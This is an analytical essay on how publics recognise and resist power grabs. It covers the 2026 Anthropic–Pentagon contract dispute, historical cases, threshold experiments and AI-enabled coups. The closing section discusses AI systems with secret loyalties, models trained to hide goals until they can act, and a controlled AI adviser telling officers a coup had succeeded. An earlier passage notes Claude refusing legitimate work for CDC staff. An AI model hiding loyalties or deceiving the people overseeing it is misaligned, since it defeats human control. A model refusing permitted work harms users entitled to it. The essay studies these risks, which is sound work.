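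Objecting to autonomous weapons because they are unreliable becomes less persuasive as AI improves, while the danger of a power grab grows, because dependable weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Amodei touched on this when he wrote that such weapons need oversight because they lack the judgement of professional troops. But if the Pentagon could legitimately cross the line once the technology worked well enough, the line would not give citizens a lasting way to recognise a power grab.

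The blogger Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. The Pentagon offered compromise wording shortly before the deadline, but Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the new text came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

### The agreement OpenAI reached

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected.

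OpenAI argued that its agreement was still safer than Anthropic's because it did not depend on contract terms alone. The military would use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI could run and update its own filters. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the users, and the company could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. OpenAI also said it had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms and had opposed the designation of Anthropic.

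Critics asked why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it had just refused to accept from Anthropic, as Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* recounts. This was partly because OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law. The February text prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but defines that prohibition by laws and directives that already bind the military, so the contract may have the same gaps they do. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, and OpenAI had its own commercial reason to describe Anthropic's contract as the weaker one.

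On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording that covers commercially bought data. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the parties had not yet formally signed the wording. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its services.

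In September The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The request does not show that OpenAI removed any safeguard. A model can also refuse legitimate work, as the commercial version of Claude did in 2025 for staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But refusal by the model is one of the few safeguards that doesn't depend on someone outside the military noticing a problem.

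The events resemble Weingast's game, in which a ruler harms one group and rewards the other for standing aside. The government punished Anthropic and gave its rival OpenAI an agreement within hours. OpenAI spoke up for Anthropic and said it had wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI companies. But by then the Pentagon had less need to settle with Anthropic.

### Two courts and two laws

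Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's ruling.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement provision of 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
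| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In the official memorandum, the government had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had first suggested that Anthropic might have secret access to deployed models, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

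The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

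The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

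Neither court ruled on whether the military may use AI in the two ways Anthropic prohibits. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. A final victory for Anthropic would protect companies that object in public, but the Pentagon could still buy from a company that doesn't object.

### "Mass" and "domestic" when the data are for sale

Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, while Amodei said some of it was legal. Both could be right if they meant different things by "surveillance". A lawyer might reserve the word for intercepting calls or searching private files, which usually requires a warrant. Someone whose location records an agency has bought from a data broker would probably call that surveillance too.

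Suppose the military considers three uses of AI. The next table gives a plain reading of how each company's published wording would apply.

| Use | Anthropic's line | OpenAI's February text | OpenAI's March text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a city's phone-location records to profile everyone who attended a protest | Crossed | Unclear, because the purchase may be legal | Crossed |
| Following one American through bought records | Probably not crossed, because one person is not "mass" | Probably not crossed | Crossed |
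| Looking for foreign agents and collecting many Americans' records along the way | Unclear | Not crossed if the search follows the listed laws | Probably not crossed, because the surveillance is not deliberate |

The March text is stricter than Anthropic's line in one respect, because it leaves out the word "mass" and prohibits deliberate tracking of any American, even with bought data. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by TechYes used a looser standard, saying that the system could not analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Under that standard, an agency might argue that searching a million records for one stated purpose was not open-ended.

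The March text is also limited to "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A user who asks a broad question about a foreign network could receive a list of Americans without having tried to monitor any of them. Proving a breach would require knowing what the user meant to do.

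The word "domestic" leaves a further gap. OpenAI's agreement binds only the Pentagon, not the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or the immigration agency ICE, as Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* points out. The post gives the personal views of Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who supports the agreement. A government that wanted to watch its own citizens would be more likely to use domestic agencies than the army.

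### A human in the loop for six seconds

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both target selection and the attack. The definition is clear if no human takes part. But an officer who approves 100 machine-selected targets in ten minutes spends six seconds on each and can hardly be judging them. The weapon is still not fully autonomous under Amodei's definition, because the officer is in the loop.

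OpenAI's contract bars the use of its models to "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This ban is therefore only as strict as those rules. The main Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack.

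OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood when the parties agreed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by changing its policy. The published excerpt gives a date for the directive on testing weapons but none for the rules that require human control, so readers cannot confirm from the excerpt that those rules are fixed.

OpenAI's stronger argument is that it supplies models only through the cloud, whereas a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its communications needs a model on board. Barak adds that a large general-purpose model is a poor choice for steering a weapon. But he expects that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets, as AI was reportedly already doing in the war with Iran. Cloud-only deployment would not prevent that, because a model in a data centre could choose where a missile should land.

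### Who could see a breach?

Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude, and it could not read the prompts. The military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people, according to Amnesty International. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Proof from journalists that Claude was involved would therefore not have shown a breach.

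OpenAI is better placed, because it runs filters on the requests and has cleared staff working with the users. Barak argues that the filters need not be perfect, since mass surveillance involves so much activity. Suppose they catch only 1 per cent of improper requests, and that each request is equally likely to be caught. The chance that a programme of 1,000 requests escapes notice is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

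or about one in 23,000. If an analyst can put a whole database into a single request, the programme escapes 99 times in 100. Filters that do not recognise a certain kind of request will also miss it every time, however often users repeat it.

Even if OpenAI detected a breach, the public would still not be informed. Cleared employees could report it to their managers, but they could go to prison for describing classified work to a journalist. If OpenAI ended the contract, outsiders might have to guess why. Barak acknowledges that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect, and notes that the public might never have learned of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden. The NSA had collected Americans' telephone records in bulk for years before Snowden leaked the evidence in 2013.

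Barak also mentions that OpenAI's leaders have promised a public announcement if the company starts working with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, a commitment that outsiders could check more easily. People would learn that a safeguard had changed without anyone having to reveal a secret operation. This would depend on OpenAI keeping its promise, and people would still have to decide whether the change called for resistance.

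### The public reacted to a quarrel

The public reacted quickly in February and March. In the days after OpenAI announced its agreement, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Built In. These figures do not measure how many people left ChatGPT for good. On 6 March, protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol.

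Workers at rival companies supported Anthropic too. Thirty-eight people working in AI filed a brief in California, arguing that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. OpenAI and Google employees filed another in Washington in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. Many of these groups had no stake in Anthropic's success.

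Businesses had more to lose, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with a federal agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government later told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Hegseth's original announcement had made no such exception, and customers had to decide what to do before the government narrowed it.

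Congress could turn either red line into a law that binds every supplier and agency. Amodei wrote that members of both parties in Congress had already opposed the government's purchase of Americans' data, but the practice was still legal when he refused Hegseth's demand. Hegseth also had to notify congressional committees of the designation, and Lin found that his letters to them did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

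All these people were responding to a public dispute. Amodei had published his refusal, Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment on social media, and OpenAI had posted parts of its contract. Nobody had shown that the military had used Claude or ChatGPT for mass surveillance or in a fully autonomous weapon. We therefore can't tell from the speed of the reaction how quickly people would learn of a breach, or whether they would at all.

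The dispute gave the public advance notice that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's limits removed. A demand like that can serve as a warning if the supplier refuses and says so, but not if it quietly agrees. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, the next supplier has more reason to agree.

### Two earlier attempts to draw lines

The tripwire capabilities that Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2024 avoid much of this difficulty, because the developer that has to act can also run the tests. Anthropic acted on a threshold of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies acted without proof that their models had crossed the threshold.

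But those tests measure what a model can do, so they cannot show how a customer uses it. A government could take a model that had passed every test and had no alarming knowledge of biology, and still use it to sort a city's residents by political opinion.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, instead asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines, with strong means of enforcement. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed it. The organisers suggested mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as possible subjects, but left governments to choose the lines.

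By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had reached no such agreement. Some regional rules exist, such as the European Union's limits on facial recognition, but they do not bind the American military. Any agreement covering the most capable AI would have to include the United States, whose government had meanwhile excluded a supplier that insisted on two of the lines the organisers had suggested.

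## How clear and how early a signal must be

Even a red line that every government accepted would be useless if people noticed too late that it had been crossed, or could not agree that it had. The seven cases differ widely in both timing and clarity.

| Case | What people could see | Who certified it | How far people agreed | Time to response | Response set in advance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
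| Moscow 1991 | Tanks, and decrees on state television | Yeltsin, as elected president | Many undecided at first | Hours | No | Coup collapsed on the third day |
| Seoul 2024 | The president's live address | Nobody needed to | Very widely that night, less so later | About 2½ hours | Yes, a vote in parliament | Martial law ended before dawn |
| Serbia 2000 | Posted results that contradicted the official total | CeSID and several parties | Widely, even among Milošević's partners | 11 days | No, the opposition set a deadline later | Milošević resigned |
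| Hungary 2010–26 | Laws passed openly, one at a time | No body that both sides accepted | Little | 16 years | Only the next election | Government voted out |
| Budapest 2025 | A published ban and threat of fines | Nobody needed to | Divided, but enough for a record crowd | About three months | Yes, a march on a set date | Marchers unpunished, police kept the technology |
| Syria 2013 | Victims, videos and rocket remains | UN inspectors, who could not name the attacker | Widely on the gas, less on what to do | 19 days, to Russia's proposal | Only "enormous consequences" | Most chemicals given up, attacks resumed |
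| Anthropic and the Pentagon 2026 | A public quarrel, but not how the military used AI | Nobody | Divided | Days | No | Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products |

In Moscow, Seoul, Belgrade and Budapest, people who resisted soon got most of what they wanted. In all four cities, many people saw the same event at about the same time or could check it for themselves. An existing organisation, such as a parliament, a coalition of parties or a city hall, told them where to go. Soldiers and police also used less force than they could have.

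Only Seoul had a legal rule for how to respond. Yeltsin and the Serbian opposition improvised. People have to act before the ruler's hold becomes too strong, but the successful publics had different amounts of time to do so. Lawmakers in Seoul had to vote within hours because soldiers were already in the building, while Serbs could take eleven days because Milošević spent them insisting on a second round.

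Seven cases cannot show that these features caused the successes. The cases are well known partly because of how they ended, and other publics had equally clear signals and lost. South Koreans also recognised martial law in 1980, but troops killed protesters in Gwangju. Serbs exposed Milošević's fraud in 1996, but he stayed in power for four more years.

A feature can also match the outcomes by coincidence. Suppose fifty features have no effect on the outcome, and each has an even chance of being present in any case. Each would have a 1 in 128 chance of being present in all four successes and absent from the other three cases. The chance that at least one of the fifty fits perfectly is about a third, and someone looking for a pattern would probably think that feature important.

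### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Experiments avoid much of this problem, because the researchers decide who faces a clear threshold and who a vague one. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and put them in a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pot held too few chips, each member lost €15.

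In the simplest version, the group needed exactly 150 chips. Each student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6 and was well worth buying if the others did the same. In the other versions, the students knew only the range the number would fall in, and a computerised wheel picked it after they had paid. Before buying, each student proposed a non-binding group target and made a non-binding pledge.

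| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With the three wider ranges, only one group out of thirty had any chance, and it was 7 per cent.

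The theory predicts the abrupt drop between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one student considers holding back a €1 chip. This saves the student 95 cents, after subtracting the lost 5-cent return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one missing chip raises the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points, which costs the student €1.50 on average. If the range is 20 chips wide, the missing chip costs only 75 cents on average, so the student gains by holding it back. The saving equals the average loss at a width of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Beyond that width, each student does better by leaving the last chips to the others, even though they all want the group to be safe.

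People facing salami tactics are in a similar position if they know that resistance will eventually become useless but don't know when. Each person can reason that staying home this time will probably make no difference.

Groups still cooperated when only the size of the loss was uncertain. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) told ten groups that they needed exactly 150 chips but that failure would cost somewhere between €10 and €20. All ten reached the threshold. This suggests that people may not need to agree on how bad a takeover would be, provided they agree on where the line is. The students did not know the experiment was about climate, which makes it somewhat safer to apply the result elsewhere.

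The comparison with politics is still loose. The students knew the odds exactly, and they faced a wheel rather than an opponent who could lie to them, bribe them or arrest them. A country is also much larger than a group of ten, and most of its people never make a pledge that the others can read.

Political lines also differ in that people can choose them. They can agree to treat a cancelled election as the limit, even if the real point of no return comes later, which removes the uncertainty about where the line is. But crossing such a line does not automatically cost everyone €15. People still have to believe that it will lead to something worse, and those who doubt it have a reason to let others take the risks.

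When fear of crossing the threshold is too weak, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a separate penalty for those who do not cooperate. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer treaty, which restricts trade with countries that have not joined. A union could penalise members who break a strike pledge, but nobody can penalise a whole population this way.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

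If uncertainty prevents people from acting together, even a late warning that reduces it should help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 40 groups of six people ten rounds to collect money. Groups that knew they needed $120 reached that sum 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240.

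Some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning after the fifth round. Forty per cent collected $120 when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, hardly more than without a warning. Seventy per cent collected it when the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. That is a large improvement, but it could be due to chance because there were only ten groups in each condition.

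*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested a harder situation with 750 people. Groups of five prepared for a threshold of around 100 tokens, then were warned halfway through that it was around 150. The groups gave much more after the warning, but only 28 per cent reached 150 when the warning was fairly precise and 36 per cent when it was very precise. Groups that had faced a vague threshold of about 150 from the start also succeeded 28 per cent of the time. A group could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had saved fewer than 50 by then could no longer reach 150.

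Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens, only 64 per cent succeeded, because reaching that target took three quarters of their tokens. All the groups that needed exactly 100 succeeded. A clear line may therefore not be enough if people must give up too much to defend it.

### The cost of waiting for clarity

Suppose a ruler takes four steps towards unchecked power. Each is easier to recognise than the one before, but leaves people less able to resist.

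| Step | Chance that enough people agree to resist | Chance that resistance still works | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the army's commanders | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Postpones an election | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Closes parliament | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Arrests opposition leaders everywhere | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Waiting until nearly everyone agrees there is a threat is the worst choice here. People would be about twice as likely to succeed if they acted on the first step, although most of them do not see that step as a threat.

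Suppose that parties, unions and churches agree beforehand that postponing an election will be the signal. If this raises agreement on the second step from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of success doubles to 0.56, although the ruler's act is no more visible than before. Even complete agreement on the last step would give only a 0.1 chance. Agreement of 0.8 on the first step, replacing commanders, would give a 0.72 chance, but governments replace commanders for many innocent reasons, so a tripwire there would often cause false alarms.

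These figures apply when a step is the only chance to resist. The gain from advance agreement is smaller if people who let one step pass can respond to a later one. Suppose people resist at the first step they agree on, and those who can agree on one step would also agree on any clearer one. Their overall chance of success is then about 0.47 without the advance agreement and 0.62 with it.

By the same arithmetic, if a certifier's finding would double agreement from 0.4 to 0.8, waiting for it is worthwhile only if the chance that resistance works stays above half its present value. CeSID avoided a long wait because its volunteers were outside the polling stations before the fraud took place.

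### Alarms that turn out to be wrong

Attempts to seize power are rare, so even a fairly accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. If an attempt occurs in 1 per cent of years, 10,000 years of government would include 100 years with an attempt. An alarm that detects 90 per cent of attempts would sound in 90 of them. If it also sounded by mistake in 5 per cent of the other 9,900 years, it would produce 495 false alarms.

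| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | About 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 10 | About 90% |

Catching more attempts would hardly make the alarm more reliable. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, even an alarm that caught every attempt would be right only about 17 per cent of the times it sounded.

Requiring two separate signs can reduce false alarms. Suppose each sign appears in 90 per cent of attempts and 5 per cent of quiet years, and the two are otherwise independent. Both then appear in 81 per cent of attempts but only 0.25 per cent of quiet years. If an attempt occurs in about one year in 100, about 77 per cent of alarms are correct. However, requiring both signs misses 19 attempts in 100, compared with 10 for a single sign. In practice the errors may be related, since one forged recording could produce both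 signs.

How reliable an alarm needs to be depends on the response it calls for. If it is right 15 per cent of the time, responding makes sense only when stopping a real takeover is worth more than five and a half times the harm of a mistaken response. An emergency session of parliament does so little harm that it would easily pass this test. A general strike or a mass refusal of orders can do much more harm, so people should demand better evidence first, which the emergency session might provide.

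Repeated false alarms also reduce trust. Suppose people are 90 per cent sure that a certifier is careful, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and think its rate is 5 per cent if it is careless. They should then give its first alarm a 61 per cent chance of being right. If that alarm proves false, their confidence that the certifier is careful should fall to 15 per cent, because a careless certifier is fifty times as likely to raise a false alarm. They should give its next alarm only an 18 per cent chance of being right.

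A justified alarm can look false. If a ruler drops a plan because the opposition has exposed it, nothing happens and the opposition seems to have panicked. The South Korean politicians who predicted martial law in late summer 2024 looked alarmist until the president declared it in December. A certifier can limit the damage to its reputation by publishing the evidence behind each alarm, so people can judge whether it was reasonable at the time.

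### Alarms as a pretext

People who want power can raise a false alarm. The Soviet committee in 1991 said it was rescuing the country from an emergency, and prosecutors say Yoon tried to create one with drones. A false claim of a stolen election can serve the same purpose. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his defeat. He had falsely told them that he had won, and many of them believed they were resisting a power grab.

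A real emergency can be just as useful as a fabricated one to a leader seeking more power. After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan's government declared a state of emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, far more people than could have taken part.

An alarm is less useful as a pretext if it gives nobody new powers. South Korea's lawmakers could use Article 77 only to end martial law, which returned the country to its situation before the declaration. A rule that let a president or a general take emergency measures whenever a certifier raised the alarm would reward anyone able to deceive or capture the certifier.

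It also helps if rivals have to confirm the same facts. In Serbia, Milošević's own coalition partners recognised Koštunica's victory. In the United States, election officials from Trump's own party and the courts rejected his claims.

### How rulers distort the signal

A ruler can also try to make resistance look hopeless. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models a regime that secretly spends resources to appear stronger than it is. Citizens learn about its strength from several media outlets, which balance telling the truth against pleasing the regime. Each citizen gets a slightly different impression from the coverage, then decides whether to revolt. They know the regime manipulates the news, but not by how much.

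In this model, more information can help the regime. For example, a regime might fall if 55 per cent of citizens revolt, and citizens might revolt only if they see at least a 0.4 chance of success, as in the strike example. If their impressions of the regime's strength are typically off by 0.05, about 90 per cent revolt and it falls. If the regime makes itself look stronger by 0.1 and citizens don't correct for this, only about 23 per cent revolt and it survives. But if their impressions are typically off by 0.5, the same exaggeration reduces the revolt only from 64 to 56 per cent, which is still just enough to topple the regime.

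More coverage makes citizens' impressions more alike, so a small exaggeration by the regime can move nearly everyone past the point where they give up. Citizens in Edmond's full model try to correct for the exaggeration, but they cannot do so fully because they don't know how much the regime has exaggerated and cannot pool what they have heard. With enough information, every regime in the model that would not collapse on its own survives.

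More reliable information has the opposite effect. If the outlets pass on only half of each exaggeration, the regime has to exaggerate twice as much for the same result, which takes more resources. Edmond calculates that a given percentage increase in reliability has twice as large an effect as the same percentage increase in quantity. Radio under the totalitarian governments of the early twentieth century spread more information but made it less reliable, and both changes helped the rulers. Social media may increase both quantity and reliability, which would hurt a regime if they rise by about the same percentage.

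AI makes it very cheap to produce more news. In Edmond's model, whether that helps a ruler depends largely on how far the outlets accommodate the regime. The model concerns how strong a regime looks, so it applies best to claims such as "the army is united". A ruler would find it much harder to persuade people that parliament was open if they could see soldiers at its doors.

### When talking makes people less willing to revolt

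Shadmehr and Bernhardt show in *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?* that whether talking freely helps citizens overthrow a ruler depends on what they are unsure about. If they know they want a change and are unsure only whether enough others will join, communication always makes a successful revolt more likely. If they are also unsure whether the next government would be better, communication can make a successful revolt less likely.

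In the simplest version of the model, two citizens each have some private information about what would follow a revolution, which succeeds only if both revolt. Under a very bad regime, both will revolt unless they learn something alarming about the alternative. One worrying rumour may not stop either of them, but if they tell each other what they have heard and find that both have bad news, they may not revolt. Talking still helps them act together, but when the regime is bad enough, this benefit is smaller than the discouraging effect, so talking makes a revolt less likely. The result also holds for a large population.

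Shadmehr and Bernhardt suggest the Iranian revolution as an example. Ayatollah Khomeini argued in a 1970 book that the clergy should control the state, but the Shah's government suppressed the book. Shadmehr and Bernhardt wonder whether so many secular Iranians would have followed Khomeini if they had been free to read and discuss his plans. If open discussion prevents a revolt, that is not necessarily a loss, because in the model people who share information make better decisions.

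People have less to argue about if the goal after a tripwire is to restore something they already know. In Seoul they wanted martial law lifted, and in Belgrade they wanted the winner of an election to take office. A signal to remove a ruler would leave much more room for doubt if people hadn't agreed on what comes next, and the ruler could add to that doubt just by letting them debate it.

### Fabricated evidence, and real evidence called fake

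AI makes it easy to fake evidence of events that might trigger resistance, which gives rulers an excuse to dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers call the benefit of such a denial the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans read about political scandals and the politicians' responses. Politicians who falsely called a true story fake won more support than those who apologised or said nothing.

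Schiff and colleagues found that the denials worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Fact-checking could also eliminate what politicians gained from them. These results are encouraging, but the experiments ended by 2023, when people had seen far fewer convincing fake videos. Viewers may since have become more willing to believe that real footage is fake.

Recent events suggest that they have, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiments. *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026) describes genuine videos that people dismissed as AI-generated, on subjects ranging from Tesla to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid, who studies faked images and video, thinks that half of what large numbers of people see online is fake. That is one expert's estimate, and much of the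 fake material presumably has nothing to do with politics.

Even a truthful warning about fakes can discredit real evidence if it does not specify which images are fake. Boero (2026), in *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*, reports that President Emmanuel Macron blamed foreign manipulation and AI-generated images for distorting what had happened during riots in France on 17 October 2026. The violence and some of the recordings were real. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, objects that Macron did not identify the images he disputed, which left people free to doubt all of them.

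Fabrication makes both kinds of mistake more likely. In the earlier example, if forgers raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the share of alarms that were right would fall from about 90 to 15 per cent. People who noticed this would start ignoring alarms, including true ones. Checking also takes time that resisters may not have. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that AI manipulation, rising costs and shrinking access to source material make it harder for journalists and other investigators to verify footage.

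A tripwire is safer if people can confirm it without relying on a recording. A forger could have produced a convincing video of ballot-stuffing in Serbia, but could not easily have changed thousands of result sheets on polling-station doors after volunteers had copied them. In Seoul, 190 lawmakers knew firsthand that they had voted, and about 2,000 people stood outside the building. A ruler could still claim that every photograph of such an event was fake, but would have to persuade people whose friends and relatives had been there.

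## Which events could mark AI being used against a population

Much of what might make an AI-enabled power grab possible would happen in software, contracts and company offices, where it is harder to see than soldiers surrounding a parliament. For example, people cannot tell by looking whom a military AI system would obey. A public tripwire has to rely on the parts that outsiders can observe.

### Three dangers, and what outsiders would see

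Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how a small group might use AI to seize a state. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The systems of April 2025 were not that capable.

One danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking for military systems that follow the commander's orders sounds reasonable. If developers train a system to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, it might work well for years, because the flaw matters only when an order is illegal. Outsiders could see the contracts, staff dismissals and perhaps some protest resignations months or years before anyone used force. But without published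 rules or independent tests, they would not know how the system would respond to an illegal order.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, passing its tests and seeming to serve the army or ministry that bought it while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about company executives, who might have AI systems build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation until the army was using systems that had it. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought judged in 2025 that doing this unnoticed to a prominent model would be very difficult. If someone later succeeded, the public might see nothing until the systems acted. Until then, outsiders could watch only for conditions that make it easier, such as a single company supplying every system, or auditors who cannot examine the training data.

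Finally, a few people might have far more capable AI than everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and may only ever be used there, so power could build up undetected. Outsiders might notice some effects, such as a party suddenly campaigning much better than its rivals, but could attribute them to talent or luck.

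Forethought also imagines officers who all rely on the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled it could have it tell every officer at once that a coup had already succeeded. The plotters Singh describes needed a radio station to "make a fact" in this way. Private messages from the adviser could have much the same effect as a broadcast, provided the officers know their colleagues are consulting it too.

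### What automation does to refusal

In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country needs many humans to cooperate, which limits how extreme the project can be. The soldiers who held back in Seoul and the miners who went on strike in Serbia withheld this kind of cooperation.

A ruler does not have to replace every soldier with AI. Suppose a coup needs 60 of an army's 100 units, and only 40 per cent of human units would obey. The coup fails if all the units are human. If AI systems that always obey replace 33 units, about 27 of the 67 human units would also obey, giving the ruler the 60 needed. The coup could then succeed even though most of the remaining soldiers refused. The ruler could succeed with fewer AI units if soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win.

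Strikes become less effective in a similar way. Suppose a general strike succeeds if it stops half of a country's work. If AI does a share *a* of the work and never strikes, the share of human workers who must join is 0.5/(1 − *a*).

| Share of work done by AI | Share of workers a successful strike needs |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 17% | 60% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% |

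A strike by everyone would still succeed until AI did half the work. But in the global game described for Serbia, people turn out only if 60 per cent of them or fewer could topple the regime. On these figures, people would stop striking once AI did about a sixth of the work, even though a strike by everyone would still succeed at that point.

The calculation wrongly treats all work as interchangeable. A few thousand power-station workers can stop more of an economy than a million clerks, so workers' leverage depends heavily on whose jobs AI takes first.

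Forethought proposes restoring the possibility of refusal by training AI to follow the law and to decline to help with a coup. Hadshar also favours this approach, and credits Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI with the idea of "law-following AI". Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But identical copies would tend to refuse or obey together, so a ruler could gain their obedience with one change to their training instead of having to win over thousands of officers. In August 1934 German soldiers swore a personal oath to Hitler. Removing the legal limits from an army's AI could have a similar effect without a public ceremony.

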